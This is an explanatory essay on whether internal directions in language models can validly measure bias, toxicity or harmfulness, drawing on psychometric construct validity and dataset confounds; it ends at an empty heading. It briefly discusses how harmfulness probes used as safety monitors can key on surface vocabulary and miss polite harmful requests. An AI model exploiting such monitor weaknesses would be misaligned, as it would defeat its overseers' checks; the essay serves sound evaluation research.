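# Can One Internal Direction Represent Bias, Toxicity or Harmfulness? Construct Validity in Interpretability

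## What it means to say that a direction represents a concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a network. One of its most common methods treats the numbers inside the model as points in a space and looks for a direction that goes with a human concept, such as the language of a text, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request. Researchers name the direction after the concept and then use it, for instance, to flag harmful requests or make a model's answers less toxic. Companies also use the method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Google team that added probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal numbers, to production deployments of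 Gemini.

Naming a direction accurately matters. If a "harmfulness" monitor actually responds to violent vocabulary, it will miss a polite request for help with fraud and flag a question about a crime novel.

### Activations and scores

A model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for that token, changes it based on the tokens that came before, and passes the new list on. The list at a given layer is the token's activation there. Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model, has 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per token. Bigger models usually have more of both.

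Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way 2,048 numbers fix a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, which nobody can picture but where arrows and angles work as usual. A direction is an arrow v of length 1 in this space. An activation h has a score on that direction, its projection, which is how far along the arrow the point lies:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are therefore much more similar than chance would usually produce, but still far from identical.

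### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions of this kind. An early sign came in 2013 from word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for single words), where the step from "king" to "queen" was nearly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The phrase caught on much later. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

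Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people meant at least three things by saying that a direction represents a concept. In the subspace sense, the concept corresponds to one direction, so the differences from king to queen, from man to woman and between all similar pairs point the same way. In the measurement sense, a linear formula reads the concept out of the activation. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts, for example by switching the output from English to French while keeping its meaning.

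Park and colleagues proved that the three senses can be unified under certain assumptions. They then tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using pairs of words that differ only in the concept. The pairs shared a direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Adding a concept's vector also changed the model's output as intended. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king", and adding enough of the male-to-female vector changed it to "queen". The same vector barely changed the odds of "King" against "king", as expected if it changes only one concept.

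This is good evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than people often cite it for. The proof covers only the model's last layer, while Lee and colleagues note that most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Training also doesn't determine how to measure angles in the last-layer space, because one can stretch and skew that space, change the word vectors to match, and leave every prediction unchanged. Park and colleagues proposed a measure, the causal inner product, that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested it by transferring concept directions from one human language to another in 17 models. It beat the plain method 50.3% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a control version with randomised axes.

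The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions is false as a claim about all concepts. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weaker claim that some concepts are represented this way is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset, and one of their examples shows how much the result depends on the choice of concept. A model trained to play the board game Othello contained the information researchers were looking for, but under a different description from the one they first tried. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but reached 99% when the researchers asked instead which discs belonged to the player about to move.

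### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

The usual starting point is a contrast set: one group of texts with the concept and one without. Difference-in-means takes the average activation of each group, μ⁺ and μ⁻, and subtracts:

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

The double bars stand for length, so the division makes v one unit long. If the texts come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A linear probe gets its direction by training. In the commonest version, logistic regression, the probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

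p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the training procedure adjusts the weights w and the threshold b until the estimates fit the labels. The direction is w, scaled to length 1.

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction to the activations while the model runs, and removal deletes their component along it:

steering: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without a contrast set. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions w₁ … wₘ. It computes a strength fᵢ for each entry, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activation as

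ĥ = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) sets out the common version, in which the strengths are f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). W_enc and b_enc are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total strength. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and after training someone has to name it by looking at the texts on which it is active.

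A toy model with two numbers per activation shows how these operations differ. Suppose switching a text from English to French moves its activation by (2, 0), and making it formal moves it by (4, 4). Difference-in-means gives v = (1, 0). A logistic-regression probe, trained until it separates the two languages as widely as possible, converges to w = (0.71, −0.71).

| Text | Activation | Score on v | Score on w | After removing v |
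|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal English | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 | (0, −2) |
| Formal English | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Informal French | (0, −2) | 0 | 1.41 | (0, −2) |
| Formal French | (4, 2) | 4 | 1.41 | (0, 2) |

The direction v is a poor detector of French, because the formal English text scores higher on it than the informal French one. The probe w makes no mistakes, because it is tilted away from formality. But v is better for steering. Adding 2v to the formal English text gives (4, 2), which is exactly the formal French text. Adding 2w gives (3.41, 0.59), which overshoots French and moves the text about a third of the way towards informal. Removing v makes the two languages indistinguishable and leaves formality intact. The cosine between v and w is 0.71, and either could reasonably be labelled "French".

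Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described this weakness of logistic regression and observed its effect in real models. They extracted "truth" directions from statements about cities, then added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as true ones. Difference-in-means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, though the two classified these statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, difference-in-means scored 0.58 and logistic regression 0.55. *MURANO* (2026) repeated one of the difference-in-means experiments on the smaller model and got 0.88 where the original had 0.85, so the difference-in-means effect looks reliable.

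*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general reason to distinguish steering vectors from probe weights. A steering vector is a displacement and a probe's weights are a rule for measuring, so the two transform differently when the space's coordinates change. They are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

### A narrow concept and a broad one

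French was a convenient choice for the toy example because language comes close to fitting Park and colleagues' definition of a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays fixed. A good translation changes little else. The language of a text is also easy to check. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for a language direction in Qwen 3.5-2B and scored the results by counting Chinese characters. Steering English prompts along the direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size.

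Harmfulness, by contrast, covers a recipe for nerve gas, a racial slur, encouragement to self-harm and the publication of somebody's home address, which have different victims, vocabularies and mechanisms. They are grouped together because people judge them bad to write or to help with, but not everyone agrees on what belongs in the group. Information about a drug's lethal dose, for example, is useful to a nurse and dangerous to a person in crisis. Translation can change a text's language while keeping its meaning, but no similar edit changes only harmfulness. Any edit that makes the nerve-gas recipe harmless also changes its topic, accuracy or purpose, so a contrast set for harmfulness always varies something else too.

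The original theory defines concepts by pairs of words, which does not work for every concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observe that word pairs cannot define truthfulness, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even king and queen are an ambiguous pair, since they are also neighbouring cards in a deck. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being about an animal. Nguyen and Leng went further and defined a binary concept as a unit vector in an idealised space, which they estimate by averaging activation differences. This definition is useful for engineering, but it assumes that a direction represents the concept, which is the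 claim in dispute. Difference-in-means has the same limitation, because it returns a direction for any two sets of texts whose average activations differ, whether or not the texts in each set have anything in common.

### Four claims in one word

When somebody writes that a direction "represents" harmfulness, they may be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be decoded, meaning that scores on the direction separate texts that have the concept from texts that do not. But a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, which is to give word types random labels and see how well the probe learns them.

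A second claim is that adding the direction to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour. This does not follow from being able to decode the concept using the direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) identified a general truth direction and domain-specific ones. Steering along the domain-specific directions moved the model towards correct answers on average, but steering along the general direction moved it slightly away from them.

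Another claim is that the model relies on the direction in its ordinary work, and the natural test is to remove the direction. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to close nested brackets. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. However, the removal test can understate reliance, since other experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism uses these directions.

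Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a full-sized model, Gemma-2-9B. They used an SAE to break a truth probe into latents. Only 12 of the 100 latents most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing latents that were in both groups flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for latents aligned only with the probe. Over five reruns, the difference was smaller, at 10.5% compared with 5.9%.

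Successfully steering a model with a direction also doesn't show that the model relies on that direction. Srivastav could switch Qwen from Chinese to English by steering in the middle layers, but removing the language direction there left the output as Chinese as before. Only removing it at the final layer had a large effect, reducing the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%.

The most demanding claim is that the direction measures this concept and no other. A direction can pass the first two tests and still fail this one. Marks and Tegmark extracted a direction from texts that had no truth value and differed only in whether the last word was a probable or an improbable continuation. When added to LLaMA-2-13B, it scored 0.70 on their scale for turning false judgements into true ones, close to the 0.77 of the direction extracted from statements about cities. It also classified some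 sets of statements accurately, because the true statements in them were mostly the probable ones, so testing it only on those sets would have suggested that it represented truth. It did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability diverged.

Marks and Tegmark could catch the error because they knew which statements were true. Researchers have no comparable ground truth for toxicity, bias or harmfulness. Each is a construct, a theoretical attribute that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from indicators such as human ratings. Psychologists, who face the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, use the term construct validity for the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. We therefore need to know what would count as such evidence for a direction called "bias", "toxicity" or "harmfulness", and whether anyone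 has it.

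## What psychological measurement requires of a construct

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what evidence a psychological test needs before publication. It introduced the term "construct validity" for tests of qualities, such as anxiety, that have no adequate ground truth to check the results against. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained what evidence these tests need in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

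### Predictions in place of a yardstick

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a Test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) That result is enough for using X to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures anxiety, since X might measure academic ambition instead. Further imaginary results help to decide between the two. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders score highest on X and psychopathic patients score lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which would be odd if it measured ambition.

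Cronbach and Meehl called a web of expected relations like this a nomological network. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things, and a test counts as a measure of the construct when its scores match what those laws predict.

A test can end up better than the judgements it started from. People first had the idea of temperature because some things feel hotter than others, and they first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. But thermometers also agreed with each other, gave steady melting points and fitted a theory of gases, so people now trust them over touch. The same could happen with a toxicity direction. If it disagrees with human raters on some comments, the raters may be wrong, but this defence works only if the direction's scores fit the rest of the network better than the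 ratings do.

In a nomological network for toxicity, scores should rise when a writer adds an insult and fall when an editor removes the insult but keeps the topic. They should help predict which comments drive people out of a conversation. They should be higher for threats than for sad news, and they shouldn't depend on a comment's length or dialect. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends writing down such a network before building the test. Freiesleben also points out that this work is easier with language models, because a researcher can give one model far more tests than any human volunteer would sit through.

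However, people have to share the same network. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. Two people who disagree about whether a slur between friends is toxic are in the same position, and no experiment on activations will settle their disagreement.

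### Separating the concept from the method

A test score always reflects how the test was done as well as what it was about. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how large this effect can be, using an example from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the word-association test, so the scores had much more to do with who was rating than with courtesy.

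Campbell and Fiske use "method variance" to mean agreement that comes from a shared way of measuring. To detect it, they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity). Measures of the same trait by different methods should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method, and the pattern of correlations between traits should be similar across methods.

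Another of their cases resembles the question of whether harmfulness is a single construct. In an interview study, people's attitudes to their fathers correlated about as highly with their attitudes to peers (0.65), who have no authority, as with their attitudes to their bosses (0.64). The 0.64 alone would have looked like good evidence for a general attitude to authority. When the researchers measured the same attitudes with a checklist, attitude to the boss correlated −0.10 with its interview version.

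For a direction, the concept corresponds to the trait, and the method is everything else about the extraction: the dataset, its labellers, the prompt format, the layer, and the choice between difference-in-means and a probe.

Reliability is agreement between measurements that are as similar as possible, so we test it by extracting the direction again from a new sample of the same data. Directions extracted from small samples can fail this test. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, with 5 to 30 examples, steering vectors extracted with the same type of prompt varied enough to hide any real differences between prompt types. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a direction will steer the model well. The occupation directions that Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) extracted from a Llama model in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*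 were highly repeatable and easy to tell apart, but they barely steered the model.

Convergent validity requires a different dataset, and preferably different labellers, because methods that aren't independent can agree by making the same mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and judged how attracted the couples were. Their judgements correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the couples exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as signs of rejection, although negative words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. A toxicity direction that agrees with an AI judge's ratings could likewise be repeating the judge's errors.

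To test discriminant validity, researchers need directions for related concepts, such as anger, profanity or negative sentiment. They can also compare a direction's scores with a property that should be irrelevant. If scores on a toxicity direction correlated 0.40 with comment length, then by Cronbach and Meehl's arithmetic at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the repeatable variation in those scores would be due to something other than toxicity.

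### An invented example

Suppose a team extracts a toxicity direction and a negative-sentiment direction from forum comments, then extracts both again from text written by a language model. The team scores the same few thousand new texts on all four directions and correlates the scores. The numbers in this table are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between scores from repeated extractions of the same direction.

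| | Toxicity, forum | Negativity, forum | Toxicity, model-written | Negativity, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, forum | (0.80) | | | |
| Negativity, forum | 0.62 | (0.80) | | |
| Toxicity, model-written | 0.45 | 0.38 | (0.70) | |
| Negativity, model-written | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.62 | (0.70) |

The two toxicity directions, which come from different datasets, correlate 0.45, while toxicity and negative sentiment directions from the same dataset correlate 0.62. Each toxicity direction is therefore more similar to the negative sentiment direction from its own dataset than to the other toxicity direction, which makes it hard to believe that toxicity generalises across datasets. A team that looked only at toxicity would see just the 0.45 and might well report that it does.

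The baseline correlation, where both the concept and the data differ, is 0.38. It should be above zero, since toxic comments are usually negative. The correlation rises by 0.07, to 0.45, when only the data differ, and by 0.24, to 0.62, when only the concept differs. Sharing a data source therefore raises the correlation more than three times as much as sharing a concept. A real connection between toxicity and negativity can't explain this difference, because it would raise the correlation across datasets as well as within them.

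The team might reply that its directions are noisy and that noise hides agreement. That is a fair point, and psychologists have a standard correction for it, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r_corrected = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂) = 0.45 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.60

So without noise the two toxicity directions would correlate about 0.60, which sounds much better. But the other cells need the same correction. The baseline rises from 0.38 to 0.51. Toxicity and negativity rise to 0.78 in the forum data and 0.89 in the model-written data, and the data source still wins easily. (Those last two figures are probably too high. If a team extracts both directions from the same comments, they share some of the same noise, and the formula assumes that they don't.)

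Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), distinguished two ways a measure can fail. It can leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation) or pick up something that isn't part of it (construct-irrelevant variance). A harmfulness monitor that responds to violent vocabulary instead of harm fails in both ways. Messick also held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, rather than of the test itself, so the same direction could be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

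### A common cause or a sum of parts

Whether one direction can represent harmfulness depends on whether scores agree and on what kind of construct harmfulness is.

Temperature is a reflective construct because it causes the readings on several thermometers, so they rise together. Socioeconomic status is usually a formative construct, which researchers build by combining income, schooling and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status without changing their years of schooling.

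The two kinds make different predictions. In the simplest reflective model, each indicator xᵢ depends on the common cause η with some strength λᵢ, plus an error of its own:

xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ

If the errors are independent and all the quantities are on a standard scale, two indicators can correlate only through η, and their correlation is λᵢλⱼ. This constrains the six correlations among four indicators. If the indicators have strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two correlate 0.72 and the last two 0.42, and the product is about 0.30. The other two ways of splitting the four into pairs give the same product (0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56). The indicators should also be unrelated once η is held fixed, which is what it means for a single common factor to account for them. Real data can violate either prediction.

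A formative construct is a weighted sum, η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and its parts can correlate in any way or not at all. Income and schooling could be unrelated and the sum would still be well defined. Low correlations therefore count against a reflective construct but not against a formative one.

People who say that a model has a harmfulness direction usually mean that harmfulness is reflective, so that one internal quantity in the model rises for nerve gas, slurs and publishing a home address. In that case, directions extracted separately for each kind of harm should share a component, and their cosines should follow the same multiplication pattern. If harmfulness is formative, the cosines can take any values, and the "harmfulness direction" is an index that researchers chose to compute.

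Difference-in-means always returns such an index. When each harmful text has a harmless partner, the difference between the two overall averages is the average of the differences for each kind of harm, weighted by the number of examples of each. Suppose four kinds of harm have perpendicular directions of equal size, so they share nothing, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. The pooled direction will have a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, which is far above chance. It will tend to score harmful texts of all four kinds above their harmless partners, and adding it will push the model along all four directions at once. These results are not evidence of a common cause, since they occur even when the four directions share nothing.

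Leaving one kind out is more informative. In the same example, a direction extracted from three kinds has a cosine of zero with the fourth and can't detect it. If the model had a single harmfulness quantity, a direction extracted from three kinds should also detect the fourth. Even if it does, the shared component might come from the method, for instance because every harmful request in the dataset is phrased as a command.

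Borsboom (2006) criticised personality researchers for a similar mistake. They had run principal components analysis, a technique that summarises many test scores with a few weighted sums, and described the five resulting components as biological tendencies that cause behaviour. But components are formative, meaning that the analysis builds them out of the scores, so it can't show that they cause the scores. A "toxicity" direction that comes from principal components analysis has the same problem.

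This criticism rests on a stricter view of validity. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of this, but a good fit with a network doesn't make a test valid. This standard is hard to meet for harmfulness, because a construct that is only the sum of its parts can't cause them.

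### From psychology to computing

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into the study of algorithms. They argued that computer scientists often confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the formula or procedure used to measure it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does, and a reader who sees only a "risk of recidivism" score cannot separate the two.

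Jacobs and Wallach also thought that many arguments about the right formula for fairness were really about what fairness means, and that people should openly treat them as arguments about values. Similarly, two bias directions may disagree because they rest on different definitions of bias, rather than because of anything in the activations. Their framework, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises it, treats validity as a matter of degree and divides it into seven kinds of evidence. One is content validity, which is whether a measure covers all the relevant aspects of the construct.

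*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criticism to geometry. It examines the habit of taking a distance between text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software assigns to whole documents, and calling it "novelty" or "bias". The paper reviews 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven gave solid evidence of reliability, one gave solid evidence of convergent validity, and none fully demonstrated discriminant validity. The grading was coarse (yes, partial or no), and Li and colleagues recommend that future reviews use independent coders. The reviewed papers also weren't about directions in activations. Still, these results are what one would expect if researchers checked only whether a score was repeatable before naming it.

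A worked example by Li and colleagues shows how hard the discriminant test is. They built a measure of gratitude from embeddings of online comments and found that features meant to capture a comment's topic predicted 78% of the variation in the measure. They treat this as a warning that the measure largely captures topic. But the topic features came from the words in the comments, and the top-scoring comments were along the lines of "Thanks!!". Words like these are most of the evidence of gratitude, so removing everything that correlates with them would also remove the concept. A discriminant test needs an independent reason for calling a feature irrelevant, which is easy to give for comment length but much harder for the vocabulary of violence.

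### Sixteen directions and a human benchmark

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) is the most direct attempt to check a whole set of directions against a psychological network. It uses 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which together contain 16 subscales for traits such as loneliness, extraversion and empathic concern. The answers give 120 correlations between pairs of subscales, for example between loneliness and life satisfaction.

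They then extracted a direction for each subscale from 14 versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. For loneliness, for example, the prompt described a person by their answers to all 114 questions, with the loneliness answers set to the maximum or minimum and the rest random. The model took the role of that person and answered open questions, such as how they spend a weekend. They used the difference in means between the two conditions as the direction. If the directions are related to each other in the same way as the human traits, the 120 cosines between them should resemble the 120 human correlations.

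The cosines correlated 0.66 with the human values in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the largest model with instruction training (extra training to follow instructions and hold a conversation). The correlation was 0.37 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and never exceeded 0.14 in the seven base models, which lack instruction training. Similar wording in the questions didn't explain the match, because controlling for it changed the average correlation across models only from 0.115 to 0.113.

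This is evidence that directions for broad human traits can form a sensible network, which supports the method as a whole. But it is weaker than the 0.66 suggests, because Hsu and colleagues picked the layer where the match was best. At a fixed depth, the match falls to 0.51. Subscales from the same questionnaire also cluster together, both in the human data and in the model. Some of that clustering may come from the questionnaires' format, and with only one questionnaire per trait, the effect of the format can't be separated from that of the trait. In small models, the directions were too unreliable for a low match to mean much.

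The steering results were mixed. Hsu and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama along each direction and recorded how its answers changed on every subscale, to test whether changing one trait changed the others as human correlations would predict. For directions from a regression on the students' scores, the pattern of changes matched the human one at r = 0.28 (p = 0.009), though a separate run on the same model gave a weaker match. For the contrast-set directions, whose cosines had matched the human data, the correlation was 0.14 (p = 0.216), which could easily be chance. That test used only the nine of 16 directions with a reliability of at least 0.3. It therefore did not show that the directions that best reproduced the human network control the answers.

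### Models are not people

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people, so these requirements may not apply to a neural network. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives good reasons for this concern. Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. When a model says that it worries about the future, the usual interpretation assumes a lasting self for whom the future could go badly, and nobody has established that a language model has one. Lin concludes that what a score can mean depends on the respondent, and that researchers should develop computational counterparts of psychological constructs instead of assuming that the human ones apply.

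This problem is serious for questionnaires but less so for a toxicity monitor, because the monitor measures texts and the model is part of the instrument. Messick explicitly allowed for scores that describe objects, such as the quality of works of art. Campbell and Fiske's matrix wasn't limited to people either. One of their examples is a study of laboratory animals in which hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated 0.87, about as high as the reliability of each measure. If two scores with different names can't be told apart, at least one of the names is unjustified, whether the scores describe animals, comments or activations.

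The network itself is harder to transfer, because toxicity and anger might be related in one way in people's judgements and in another inside a model. Freiesleben would still start from the human network, because people will read a word like "reasoning" or "morality" in its ordinary sense, and would revise the network if models turn out to differ. This seems right. It also limits the objection, because a direction shouldn't be labelled with the human word if the human concept doesn't carry over to the model.

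Borsboom and colleagues require that the attribute cause the scores. Psychologists find this very hard to test because they can rarely change a trait and leave everything else alone. Interpretability researchers can test it more easily because they can edit an activation and run the model again on the same text. Freiesleben doubts that this method has achieved much yet for broad concepts, since the clear successes concern narrow ones such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition.

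Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of the differences between people doesn't describe what happens inside any one of them. Similarly, a direction that separates toxic comments from harmless ones across a dataset may not describe how a language model processes a particular comment.

Psychologists often fall short of these standards themselves. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Demanding a complete network for every direction would be unfair when most questionnaires don't have one. A two-by-two matrix is a much smaller demand because it requires only two concepts and two datasets, and the model can do all the scoring.

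## How the choice of examples shapes the direction

A direction extracted by difference-in-means contains every average difference between the two groups of texts, including ones the researcher never thought about. If the toxic comments in a dataset are mostly about politics and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the "toxicity" direction is partly a politics direction. Collecting more comments from the same sources won't remove this difference in topic.

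### Adding up the differences

Suppose each property of a text, such as being political or containing a swearword, adds its own vector uₖ to the activation. Let pₖ⁺ be the share of toxic texts that have property k, and pₖ⁻ the share of harmless texts that have it. Subtracting the averages gives

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = u_toxic + Σₖ (pₖ⁺ − pₖ⁻) uₖ + sampling noise

A property that is equally common in both groups of examples doesn't affect the direction. Any other property contributes in proportion to its imbalance between the groups. A larger dataset reduces the noise but not the effect of this imbalance.

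In the invented example below, toxicity adds a vector of length 1, and all the vectors are perpendicular to each other. Each row includes the imbalances of the rows above it.

| New imbalance | Length it adds | Cosine of the direction with toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| Topic: 70% of toxic and 20% of harmless comments are political, which shifts activations by 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Wording: 60% of toxic and 10% of harmless comments contain swearwords, which shift activations by 2 | 1 | 0.58 |
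| Format: only the toxic comments are chat messages, which shifts activations by 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Source: the toxic comments come from a different website, which shifts activations by 3 | 3 | 0.28 |

The final direction has a cosine of 0.28 with toxicity and 0.83 with the difference between the websites. It would still separate the two groups in this dataset very well. But all else being equal, a harmless comment from the first website scores higher (2.5) than a toxic comment from the second (0.28).

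Real activations aren't simple sums like this, since the effect of a swearword depends on the sentence around it. A trained probe can tilt away from politics, as the French probe tilted away from formality. But the website and the label always go together in this dataset, so no method, including training a probe, could separate them without more data.

### The same questions in seven kinds of prompt

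Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the format alone can matter. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2 and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, such as whether it would accept a change to its goals. For each behaviour, they extracted a direction from the same 250 questions in seven ways. In the simplest, they appended an answer that did or didn't show the behaviour and read the activation at that answer. Other versions began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, and some left out the answer.

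Braun and colleagues computed directions for the same behaviour from different types of prompt, and the cosine similarity between two such directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Different samples of 200 to 500 examples of one prompt type gave directions with cosines above 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. The token at which the researchers read the activation explains part of them. They read it at the answer when the prompt included one, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses. But directions also differed when this position was the same, with cosines as low as 0.25 between prompt types with an answer and from 0.32 to 0.44 between those without one.

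The steering effects, however, were similar. Every prompt type moved the answers the intended way on average, and none was clearly the best. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which uses the same model and datasets, suggests that the seven directions may still not be interchangeable. Across datasets, the effects of different prompt types were highly correlated, above 0.8 for many pairs, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was easy to steer with the others. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and the effects of the direction from five worked examples were negatively correlated with those of many others. Two directions with the same average effect could therefore work on different questions. Steering also moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, and between 3% and 50% in individual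 datasets.

Another reason similar steering effects are weak evidence of a shared concept is that many different directions can have the same effect on a model's output. This problem is called non-identifiability.

### Why some directions settle faster than others

The thesis also measured how many examples a direction needs before it stabilises. It compared directions computed from small samples with one computed from 500 pairs of activations. For most datasets, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Directions for the behaviours that were easiest to steer usually stabilised with the fewest pairs. For these behaviours, the activation differences from individual pairs were also the most similar in direction.

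A simple model explains the link. Suppose the difference from a single pair has cosine ρ with the final direction, and the rest of it is independent noise. A direction from n pairs then has a cosine with the final one of about

1 / √(1 + (1 − ρ²) / (nρ²))

With ρ = 0.5, ten pairs give 0.88. With ρ = 0.25, ten pairs give 0.63, and reaching 0.88 takes 50. These values of ρ are realistic. In the most steerable datasets, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the vector average of all the differences, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If the individual differences all have the same length, their average cosine with the final direction is one divided by that ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

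Fast settling is good evidence of reliability, but a confound can also produce it. In the thesis, directions settled fastest for prompts with an instruction and no appended answer, where ten pairs were enough to reach 0.95 in most datasets. Braun wrote the encouraging and discouraging instructions for each dataset as a whole. The contrast between their wordings is therefore part of every individual difference, and the agreement it produces is not evidence about the behaviour. The faster settling did not clearly improve steering.

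### Antonyms in three formats

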